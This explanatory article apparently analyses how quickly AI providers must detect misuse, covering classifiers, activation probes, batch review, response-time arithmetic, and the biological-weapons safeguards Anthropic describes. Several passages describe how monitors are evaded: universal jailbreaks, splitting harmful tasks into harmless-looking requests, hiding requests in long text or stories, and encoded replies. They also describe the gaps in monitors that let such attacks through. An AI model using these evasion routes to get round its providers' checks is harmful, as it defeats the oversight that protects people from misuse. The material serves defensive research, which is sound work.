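# How fast misuse must be detected for different kinds of AI harm

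## How AI misuse is detected and what sets the deadline

AI misuse occurs when a person uses an AI model to cause harm. The person may ask the model for information, such as help with a weapon or a fraud, or may direct an agent to do the damage. An agent is a model that takes actions like sending emails or running commands. Hijacking someone else's agent is also misuse. Most people use the strongest models through online services run by companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Every request to these services passes through the provider's systems, so the provider has a chance to notice misuse and stop it.

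The value of that chance depends largely on how quickly the provider acts. A provider can check a request before answering it, suspend an account minutes later, or review stored conversations the following week. Slower checks can be more careful, and they delay fewer innocent users. But closing a thief's chatbot account achieves little if he has already emptied someone's bank account.

### The layers between a user and a harmful result

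The innermost safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Some users try to get around this with jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, and attackers can try again. Providers therefore add monitors, which are systems separate from the model's own training that read requests, answers or actions and flag harmful ones.

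The fastest monitors use real-time blocking, also called synchronous blocking, in which the check must finish before the user receives an answer or an agent's action runs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system for the model Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, which are language models that Anthropic trained to separate harmful from permitted exchanges, check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, which at launch covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a variant that uses an activation probe, a small classifier that reads Astra's internal numbers while the model is writing and checks for patterns that tend to precede harmful text. When the probe finds one, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks the answer.

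A provider can also intervene without blocking anything. If a classifier flags a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt to steer Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this response steering.

With delayed detection, the service keeps running during the check, and a response follows within seconds to hours. OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on most of Astra's work with tools. It targets agents that step outside their user's instructions, which is slightly different from misuse, but the timing problem is the same. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions during the work, and it can pause or end the conversation when it finds something serious. Because the monitor doesn't hold actions back while it checks them, OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

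Batch review comes later still. The provider analyses stored traffic hours to weeks after the fact, often across many requests or accounts. Offline monitors cannot intervene immediately, but they are free of a real-time system's limits on computing and delay, and Anthropic reports that they perform better as a result. They can also detect misuse that is not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose separate messages all look ordinary.

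Batch review requires stored prompts and answers, but some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep this data once it has processed a request. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced 30-day retention so that it could compare activity across time and accounts, and many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in which the data stays in storage that the customer controls and the automated review runs there.

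Flagging misuse stops it only if a person or system acts on the flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection as ways to find misuse. When an account crosses OpenAI's risk thresholds in biology or cybersecurity, the company can add monitoring, block more strictly, withdraw the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with more steps for threats of violence. An automated system flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and OpenAI bans the user for a serious breach. A small number of cases are investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

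In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a Canadian user's account. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the activity fell short of its threshold for referral. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Turki (2026) recounts these events and the subsequent apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. The ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI did not detect a second account until police named the suspect, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI has since changed its threshold so that a similar case would go to the police. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI detected the first account months beforehand, and banning it could not physically stop the user from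 carrying out a shooting.

### The deadline rule

An old idea in computer security, which the security writer Winn Schwartau calls time-based security, is that a system is secure if its protection holds off an attacker for longer than it takes to detect the attack and react. He writes this as P > D + R, where P is protection time, D is detection time, and R is reaction time.

Schwartau's main example is a jewellery shop. The window gives almost no protection, the alarm registers the smashed glass in about a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds. He does the same calculation for a company network whose alarm detects an intrusion in 10 seconds. Notifying the person on duty takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds.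 Detection takes only 10 seconds of that total, and almost all of the rest is the time people take to respond.

For AI misuse the clock has to start a little later than in Schwartau's version, because a provider cannot react to a plan in somebody's head. It starts at the first visible evidence: the earliest request, answer or action from which a monitor could tell that something is wrong. It runs out at the point of no return, the last moment at which the provider can still prevent the harm. The response time is the time from the first visible evidence until a countermeasure takes effect, and it has four parts:

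*response time = wait until the monitor runs + scoring + human review + enforcement*

The provider acts in time only if this sum is shorter than the time from the first visible evidence to the point of no return. Real-time blocking cannot be late because it holds the answer or action until the check is done, but it can still miss the harm.

In an invented example, a harm becomes irreversible 12 minutes after the first evidence of it appears. The monitor runs every 5 minutes and takes 30 seconds to score what it reads. A human reviewer takes 10 minutes, and suspending the account takes 1 minute. In the worst case, the evidence appears just after the monitor has run and waits the full 5 minutes for the next run.

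| Step (worst case, in minutes) | With human review | Without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the monitor runs | 5 | 5 |
| Scoring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human review | 10 | 0 |
| Suspension | 1 | 1 |
| **Response time** | **16.5** | **6.5** |
| Time available | 12 | 12 |

With review the provider is four and a half minutes too late. Without it, the provider has five and a half minutes to spare.

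When a person reviews the flag, the steps after the wait take 11.5 minutes, so the provider meets the deadline only if the monitor runs within 30 seconds of the evidence appearing. If the evidence is equally likely to appear at any point in the five-minute cycle, that happens one time in ten. Running the monitor every 20 seconds would let the provider meet the deadline with human review, with 10 seconds left in the worst case. Cutting the review from 10 minutes to 5 would also be enough.

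The spare time in the right-hand column also leaves room for a monitor to miss something. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and a monitor with imperfect recall may miss the evidence on its first run and catch it on the next. That adds 5 minutes and brings the total to 11.5 minutes, which is still in time, but a second miss would make detection too late.

Human reviewers slow the response, but they also throw out false alarms. Without them, every harmless user whom the monitor flags loses the account at once. The share of harmless cases that a monitor flags is its false positive rate, and since nearly all users are harmless, even a low rate can mean that most suspensions hit the wrong people. A sensible solution is to pause first and review afterwards. In the example, if a pause takes as long to apply as a suspension, it would take effect after 6.5 minutes at most,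 and the reviewer could then take as long as necessary. OpenAI does something similar with the monitor that runs alongside Astra. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, a paused task may go to the user, who looks at what the agent was doing before letting it continue. When software uses Astra directly through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops without that option. OpenAI admits that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

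Two of the four terms, enforcement and human review, can also depend on the customer rather than the provider. Some requests to Astra carry nothing that links them to earlier ones. OpenAI's monitor still reads them and can alert the customer, but it cannot pause the conversation automatically, so enforcement takes as long as the customer takes to act. Under Anthropic's arrangement for customer-held data, flags go to the customer's staff for review, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at them. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if a bank's security team doesn't read its alerts until Monday morning, the response can take up to a weekend, however fast the monitor is.

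Many real harms build up gradually, without the single deadline that the rule assumes. To deal with this, where protection is zero or unknown, Schwartau stops comparing it with D + R. He instead treats D + R as the length of exposure and asks how much damage an attacker can do in that time. If an agent is deleting files one after another, responding after ten minutes is worse than responding after two, but much better than not responding at all.

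### Three questions to ask of every harm

How fast misuse must be detected depends mostly on whether the harm can be undone, how much time passes between the evidence and the harm, and whether a single request can reveal the misuse.

Misuse can be detected later if the harm can be undone. If an administrator can restore deleted files from a backup, the victim can still get them back when the provider detects the deletion a day later, though restoring them takes some money and effort. Data theft can't be undone this way, because whoever has a copy keeps it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses data theft as its example of a harm for which catching the culprit afterwards may not be enough.

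The time available in the deadline rule is the gap between evidence and harm, which varies enormously. For misused agents, Pramod and colleagues measure the gap in messages, and the median in one family of attacks was two. Anthropic expects a novice who wants a biological weapon to need a model's guidance for weeks or months. A ten-minute human review would be far too slow for those agent attacks but would use little of the time available in the biological case.

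How early misuse can be detected depends on whether a single request reveals the harm. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into an attack. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect this, however fast it runs. Anthropic therefore argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient.

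A provider can build a monitor that acts quickly and also takes earlier requests into account, although this costs more. OpenAI already gives its monitors more context for accounts that it rates as higher risk. Combining speed and context matters most when a harm is irreversible, leaves little time to respond, and becomes visible only across many requests. A filter that checks single messages would miss such a harm, and a weekly review would catch it too late. If a harm is just as irreversible but takes months to carry out and shows early signs, the provider has time for a slower, more careful review.

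### When help is delivered and when it is used

For harms that begin with information, "the gap between evidence and harm" is ambiguous because it could end when a model delivers help or when a person uses it, which can be months later. The provider's control mostly ends at delivery, since closing an account does not take back an answer someone has saved. The provider may therefore have only seconds after the request to stop the harm, even if nobody is harmed until the following year.

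How much this matters depends on how much help the person needs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that non-experts who want a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over a long period. If so, banning the person in the second week withholds every later answer. But the report also considers a user who gets a good plan in a short time and then carries it out over a longer period without the model. That user gets most of the uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, in one sitting, and only a check before the answer is delivered can prevent it. Anthropic thinks a person with months available is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice. It says it has no confident view of how likely the short version is, and it left that version out of its main analysis.

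OpenAI similarly worries less about a single bad answer getting past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. This assumption seems reasonable for work that goes wrong often and in unforeseen ways. It becomes weaker as models get better at predicting what will go wrong and covering it all in the first answer.

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak in 1 to 10 days. This protects against later attempts but does nothing about help the model has already given. At that point, the provider can only alert people who can act before the help is used. They are mostly outside the company, such as the police, a bank that can hold a payment, or a software maker that can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

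With agents, there is almost no distinction between the AI's help and the harm. When an agent runs a command that wipes a disk, the two are the same event, so no one has time to intervene.

### Models that nobody is watching

All of this assumes that a provider runs the model for its users, which may not be true of an open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a private copy. Nobody monitors the requests to that copy, and there is no account to suspend. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a user with some skill can remove them with further training. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its own service, but a user who objects can run the same model on their own hardware.

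An episode from June 2026 suggests how downloadable models limit the value of monitoring. The US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and could produce the same exploit code. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in stressing the comparison because it was defending its own product, and it described the tasks as routine defensive work, well short of what Fable 5 can do. Still, if a downloadable model does a task equally well, even a perfect real-time filter on Fable 5 mainly sends attackers to that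 model. Fast detection protects most when the served model can do harmful things that downloadable models cannot, and each release of stronger open weights leaves fewer of them.

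## Checks that run before an answer is delivered

A provider that blocks misuse in real time has no deadline for detecting it afterwards, but it has to check all traffic, so harmless users have to wait too. In January 2025, Anthropic's filters added almost a quarter to the cost of running its model. A year later, it had a version that needed about 96% less computing than the previous generation, which makes it practical to check far more kinds of request before answering.

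### From the prompt to the last word

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Chat services usually stream the answer, which means they show each token as soon as the model produces it. Streaming lets users start reading almost at once, but it makes filtering harder, because a user may read the first half of a harmful answer before the model has written the second half.

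The earliest check is on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, in which an input classifier reads the whole prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained the classifier on artificial examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

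If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the text at every token. It predicts from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer is cut off if the score crosses a threshold. Each classifier covers a weakness of the other. For example, a user can ask for a reply in a code that the output classifier can't decode, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block requests that set up such codes. When Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of attack prompts, 14% succeeded against a model that relied on its refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

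Stopping the stream only helps if the service has not yet sent the harmful tokens. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have bypassed the filter completely. The output classifier had correctly flagged the text, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred English words, after the flag.

Providers differ in how much text they hold back. The option that holds back the least is to release each token as soon as it has been scored. OpenAI's pause for Astra holds text back only when an activation probe flags something suspicious, and only until a second check is complete. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced this system with Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, and had to train a separate probe for each because internal patterns differ between models.

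The strictest option is to hold the entire answer. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, says the company may do this to a user who seems to be breaking its rules. Streaming doesn't begin until the extra checks have finished, and if the answer fails them, the user receives no tokens. The guide suggests that developers show a loading spinner in the meantime. OpenAI's help page for users, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that a check can delay a response and that seeing a notice about a check does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule.

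Most of these systems also pass doubtful cases from a check that uses little computing to one that uses more. For every conversation with a GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI first runs fast classifiers that determine only whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model, the "safety reasoner", determines which category of OpenAI's threat list the answer falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. A student's question about how viruses replicate may therefore trigger the second check even though the answer is very unlikely to be blocked. The second check uses some additional computing and may briefly delay the answer.

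### How checking everything became affordable

The first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and tested them on the topic of chemical weapons. In an automated test, these classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

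The design also had a gap because the output classifier checked answers without the prompt. Attackers learned to scatter a request through a longer, harmless text, or to have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But running a larger classifier on every answer increased the compute needed for the filter by half.

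To reduce the compute needed, a smaller classifier screened every exchange first and sent about 10% of them on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one, at about a third of the size, uses about 0.33. Running the larger one on 10% of exchanges adds an average of 0.10, for a total of about 0.43 units per exchange instead of 1.

This works because a flag from the cheap classifier triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic could therefore accept many false alarms in order to miss few attacks, and a weaker model was good enough. The arrangement, together with newer classifier models and more efficient software, was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. The newer models and software alone cut the cost by two thirds.

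In this arrangement the lightweight classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the next saving had to come from there. Activation probes suited this role because the guarded model has already computed the numbers that a probe uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in earlier work at Anthropic (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) that simple probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

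In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on both scores, weighted nearly equally. On recorded attacks, the combination did much better than either part alone, apparently because a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes.

| Anthropic's filter | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
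|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest filter adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. This fall in cost is the best-supported result in the table. The weakness rates for the last three designs are based on two, five and one discoveries respectively, too few to rank the designs with confidence. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the new design.

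Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes that read only the prompt and set two thresholds for the scores. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and a language model decides the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided these cases, about 8% of the total, the combination made fewer errors than Flash did when it read everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

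Google's version saves a little more by letting the probe decide alone when its score is very high or very low. But if the probe is confidently wrong about a harmless prompt, no second check corrects it. In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

### Finding the harmful part of a long session

A chat filter can block or pass each exchange as a unit. This works less well for agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and mix ordinary work with harmful work. If a monitor shows only that a session contains something harmful, the provider can't tell whether the model refused a bad request or carried it out.

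In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI describe a probe designed around this problem. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the internal numbers of the company's model, Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 501 billion in Beam. At every token, it takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam, compresses them to 64, and updates a running summary of the session, from which it computes a harm score between 0 and 1.

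The summary carries information forward, so the score for a command to overwrite a database can depend on what the user asked for ten messages earlier. The summary also has a fixed size, so the work per token doesn't grow as the session gets longer.

Reflection AI built the training data from about 52,000 conversations, which came from deployment, outside suppliers and an automated attacker that tried to persuade agents to carry out cyberattacks. A language model divided each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation. In a second stage, a language model answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using everything before it as context. If an answer was uncertain, the model worked through more specific questions or followed both possible paths. A chunk received a label only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced just over a million labelled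 chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful.

A chunk can contain both the agent's reasoning and the command that follows from it. If only the command counted as harmful, training would penalise the probe for flagging the reasoning early, when an alarm is most useful.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in conversations outside its training data, and a text monitor based on Moonshot's large language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

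That 5% applies to harmless conversations from the same difficult collection as the attacks, so it doesn't mean that one ordinary user in twenty would set off the alarm. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the same setting flagged 0.56%, or about 18 sessions. A provider that wanted to flag only 1% of the difficult harmless conversations would have to accept much lower recall, 65.0% for the probe and 27.7% for Kimi K3.

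The probe outperforms the text monitor, Kimi K3, but by less than the main figures suggest. At the 5% setting, the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%, although it stays ahead when the two are compared at equal false alarm rates. The probe had trained on a million examples of this task, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given a policy prompt and a single attempt at each chunk. The probe's advantage is in locating harm within a conversation, since the two are almost level at detecting whether a conversation contains any harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%.

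For real-time blocking, the timing of the first alert matters as much as recall. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations in the test, the probe first raised an alert before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865, about two thirds. It raised its first alert later in 795 and never raised one in 168. A later alert can still come in time, because the first harmful chunk may be the user's request and the model may still be planning its reply when the alert comes. In other cases, the model will already have given some help.

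### What a short delay adds up to

A check that needs little computing power can still make users wait noticeably longer. Reflection AI measured the computing load and the wait by running Beam on four of Nvidia's B300 chips for 64 simultaneous users and releasing each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four chips, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth chip reserved for the probe, output dropped by only 0.6%. But the fifth chip adds expense, and output per chip was about 20% lower than with four chips and no probe.

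Delay matters more for agents than for chat because agents work in steps, and a check that holds back each step adds its delay every time. If a hypothetical check takes 300 milliseconds, a person waiting for one chat reply will barely notice it, but an agent that needs 200 checked steps to do a job will finish 60 seconds later.

The minute added by the checks matters more when steps are short. The checks lengthen the run by 3% if each step takes ten seconds, because the run then lasts over half an hour, and by 30% if each step takes one second.

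The same arithmetic explains why providers put a fast check in front of a slow one. For example, a probe that takes 20 milliseconds might pass 5% of steps on to a careful check that takes 2 seconds.

| Invented design | Added to one chat reply | Added to a 200-step agent run |
|---|---|---|
| 300-millisecond check on everything | 0.3 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2-second check on everything | 2 seconds | 400 seconds |
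| 20-millisecond probe, then the 2-second check on 5% | 0.02 seconds, or 2.02 seconds one time in twenty | 24 seconds |

On average, the combination is faster than the 300-millisecond check, and the steps most likely to be harmful still get the full two-second check. But the delay is uneven. Most users never notice the filter, while someone who works in biology or computer security may trigger the slow check several times a day.

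Providers can also shorten the user's wait by running the prompt check while the model writes, as long as the service releases nothing until the check is done. If the check finishes first, it adds no delay. This helps less with an agent's commands, because the next step often depends on what the last command returned.

If the agent continues while the check runs, it doesn't have to wait, but the check still uses computing power. OpenAI takes this approach with the monitor that looks for Astra stepping outside its instructions, and reports a "significant compute cost" for running it on all of the model's work with tools.

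### Why a slower monitor can be more accurate

A filter that checks an answer as it streams has to judge unfinished text. Two answers can begin with the same harmless passage, after which one becomes a chemistry lesson and the other becomes instructions for a weapon. A filter that sees only that passage cannot tell them apart. Waiting for more of the answer makes the decision easier.

Even the fastest filters wait a little so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average when the probe is in use. Without this smoothing, the probe missed more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

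With more time, a larger model can also do the checking. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. A slow check can also use several questions about the same passage and compare the answers. Reflection AI's labelling process works this way, and it would be far too slow and expensive to run on live traffic. But the company had to run it only once, to produce labels for training the probe, so much of the careful work was done when no user was waiting. This may be why such a small probe could outperform a large language model that checked each chunk only once.

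Extra computing doesn't always make a monitor more accurate. In Google's tests, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall error than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pro raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions, 6.7% against 14.1%, but it missed 16.0% of short attack prompts, nearly twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model monitor and found no significant improvement. A slow monitor is more accurate when it uses the time to see more of the evidence or to examine it more than once. The provider may get little for the extra cost if the monitor reads the same prompt once with the same instructions.

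### What test results leave unknown

For the complete GPT-5.6 system, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test cases, which specialists and OpenAI staff had checked, were deliberately hard. They included borderline examples from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of misuse that had not yet appeared in practice. The figures therefore don't measure the share of real misuse that the system catches. They are also hard to judge because OpenAI reports no false positive rate alongside them, and a monitor can reach any recall by flagging enough conversations.

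The breakdown is more informative.

| Share of test cases flagged | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI does not say whether all three figures refer to the same cases. Assume that they do, and that "overall" means at least one check flagged the case. If the two checks missed cases independently, about 5% of the cybersecurity cases would get past both, but 19.4% did. In biology, the expected figure is about 1% and the actual figure is 5.2%. The two checks apparently often miss the same cases, so a second check helps much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

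A fixed test set also doesn't account for attackers adapting. Before GPT-5.6 was released, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the model's safeguards over several rounds. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests) for cybersecurity. The institute had advantages that real attackers lack, such as seeing the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts during its attacks. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

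Reflection AI's replay of recorded attacks has the same limitation, because the automated attacker had never faced the probe and so couldn't learn what sets it off. The attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of attempts. With the probe added, only 0.56% of attempts both succeeded and went unflagged. Even without adapting to the probe, the attacker had at least one successful, unflagged attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks in the replay.

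A monitor can also fail when its input changes in ordinary ways that aren't meant to fool it, such as getting longer. One of the simplest probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when they placed harmful requests inside very long prompts full of computer code. The probe averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful lines among several hundred thousand tokens had almost no effect. A probe that looks for the highest-scoring short stretch missed only 3%. Tests on short prompts alone would have made the first probe seem fairly good.

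The improved probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages and 42% of those that another model had placed inside a story. The Iris probe also performed unevenly. It was built for long agent sessions, and when Alfano and colleagues gave it single requests outside a session, all three text monitors they tested separated harmful from harmless requests better than it did at low false positive rates. Their main test may also be somewhat easier than real traffic, because they left out chunks that the labelling process could not clearly classify.

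Providers would most like to know how much misuse gets past the filter in live use, but test sets can't measure that. Providers also can't calculate recall for live traffic, because they don't know how many harmful cases the filter missed. Anthropic can measure that its newest filter refuses about one query in 2,000, but that rate doesn't show how many harmful queries got through. To estimate that number, the company would have to recheck a sample of stored traffic with a slower, more thorough monitor. It can't do this for customers with zero data retention, because their traffic isn't stored.

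## Biological weapons and instructions that cannot be taken back

Anthropic chose biological weapons as the first harm for which it checks every answer before the user sees it, even though an amateur's attempt to build one would probably take weeks or months, which seems to leave time for a slow and careful review. Anthropic explained why in the safeguards report published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which remains the fullest public argument about the timing of such checks.

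The report is about people with a basic scientific education who try to obtain, make or use a weapon. Biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted said this work takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to have one or more steps where people get stuck. Anthropic therefore expected novices to need repeated help, and it did not design its filters to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as a chemical formula, although the filters often block them anyway.

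### Why a slow project needs a fast check

A biological weapon may take months to make, but closing a user's account doesn't take back the answers they already have. A slow review therefore protects more when the user asks the questions over a longer period, and the user controls that timing.

Suppose a project needs 40 answers and the user asks two questions a day. Every evening, a review of stored traffic has a 30% chance of catching the user and closing the account. On average, the user gets about 7 answers before this happens, and has about a 1 in 900 chance of getting all 40. If the user instead asks all 40 questions in one afternoon, they get every answer before the first review begins.

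| Questions per day | Days needed for 40 answers | Average number of answers delivered | Chance of getting all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 15.7 | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 25.3 | 34% |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 100% |

A more accurate review would not help in the last row, because an evening review would come too late even if it caught every harmful user.

The first row is probably too optimistic, because it treats each evening as a fresh chance to catch the user. If the review misses someone because of how they disguise their questions, it will probably miss them again the next day. In the extreme case, it catches 30% of such users on the first evening and never catches the rest. The average number of answers then rises from about 7 to almost 29, even at two questions a day.

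A banned user can also open another account, and still has the answers from the first one. If each ban delays the user by three days, someone who asks two questions a day and faces the original 30% risk will be banned between five and six times, on average, before getting the fortieth answer. The bans stretch the questioning from 20 days to about 37, which is only an inconvenience for someone who has set aside several months.

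Checking each answer before delivery gives 40 chances to withhold one, whether the questions arrive in an afternoon or over a month. These checks also matter because there may be nobody else in a position to intervene later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives two reasons for treating even a modest increase in this risk as a priority: robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and an attack may come without early warning signs. The months between the last answer and the attack are of little use if no one notices the project.

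### What it takes to get past the filter

Anthropic had promised safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. It interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, not stopping every attempt. The path it worried about most was a highly effective universal jailbreak, which works across many questions and leaves the answers accurate and detailed. A trick that works for a single question is much less useful to someone who needs dozens of answers. People could easily find universal jailbreaks online for most models protected only by refusal training.

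Anthropic ran a public challenge to find out how hard it was to develop universal jailbreaks against classifiers. Participants tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader compared each answer with a list of expected details and told the participant how well it scored. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after they had answered seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours, so a method that worked on one question didn't automatically work on the next.

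Fifty hours is not much for someone with months available, but only about 1% of those who passed the first question managed it. The grader also told participants when they had a good answer, which made the challenge easier in that respect than a real attack, where a novice would often have no way of knowing.

The result is weaker evidence about the filter Anthropic deployed. The challenge used earlier classifiers, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. For Opus 4, it deployed smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms, and it warned that both changes could make the filter less robust. However, the version it prepared for release blocked 98.3% of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. That is encouraging, but the test used recorded attacks, and a real attacker could adapt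 to the new filter.

Anthropic also found that jailbroken answers tended to be worse. Across the eight questions, they earned about 69% as many points for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. But on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, and participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. A patient attacker could probably extract more detail than they did.

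### What slower checks can still do

The slower safeguards mainly keep a jailbreak from working for long. Anthropic's offline classifiers search stored traffic for attacks that the real-time filter missed. Outside contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to reach a model. A bug bounty program pays people who report universal jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered up to $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part.

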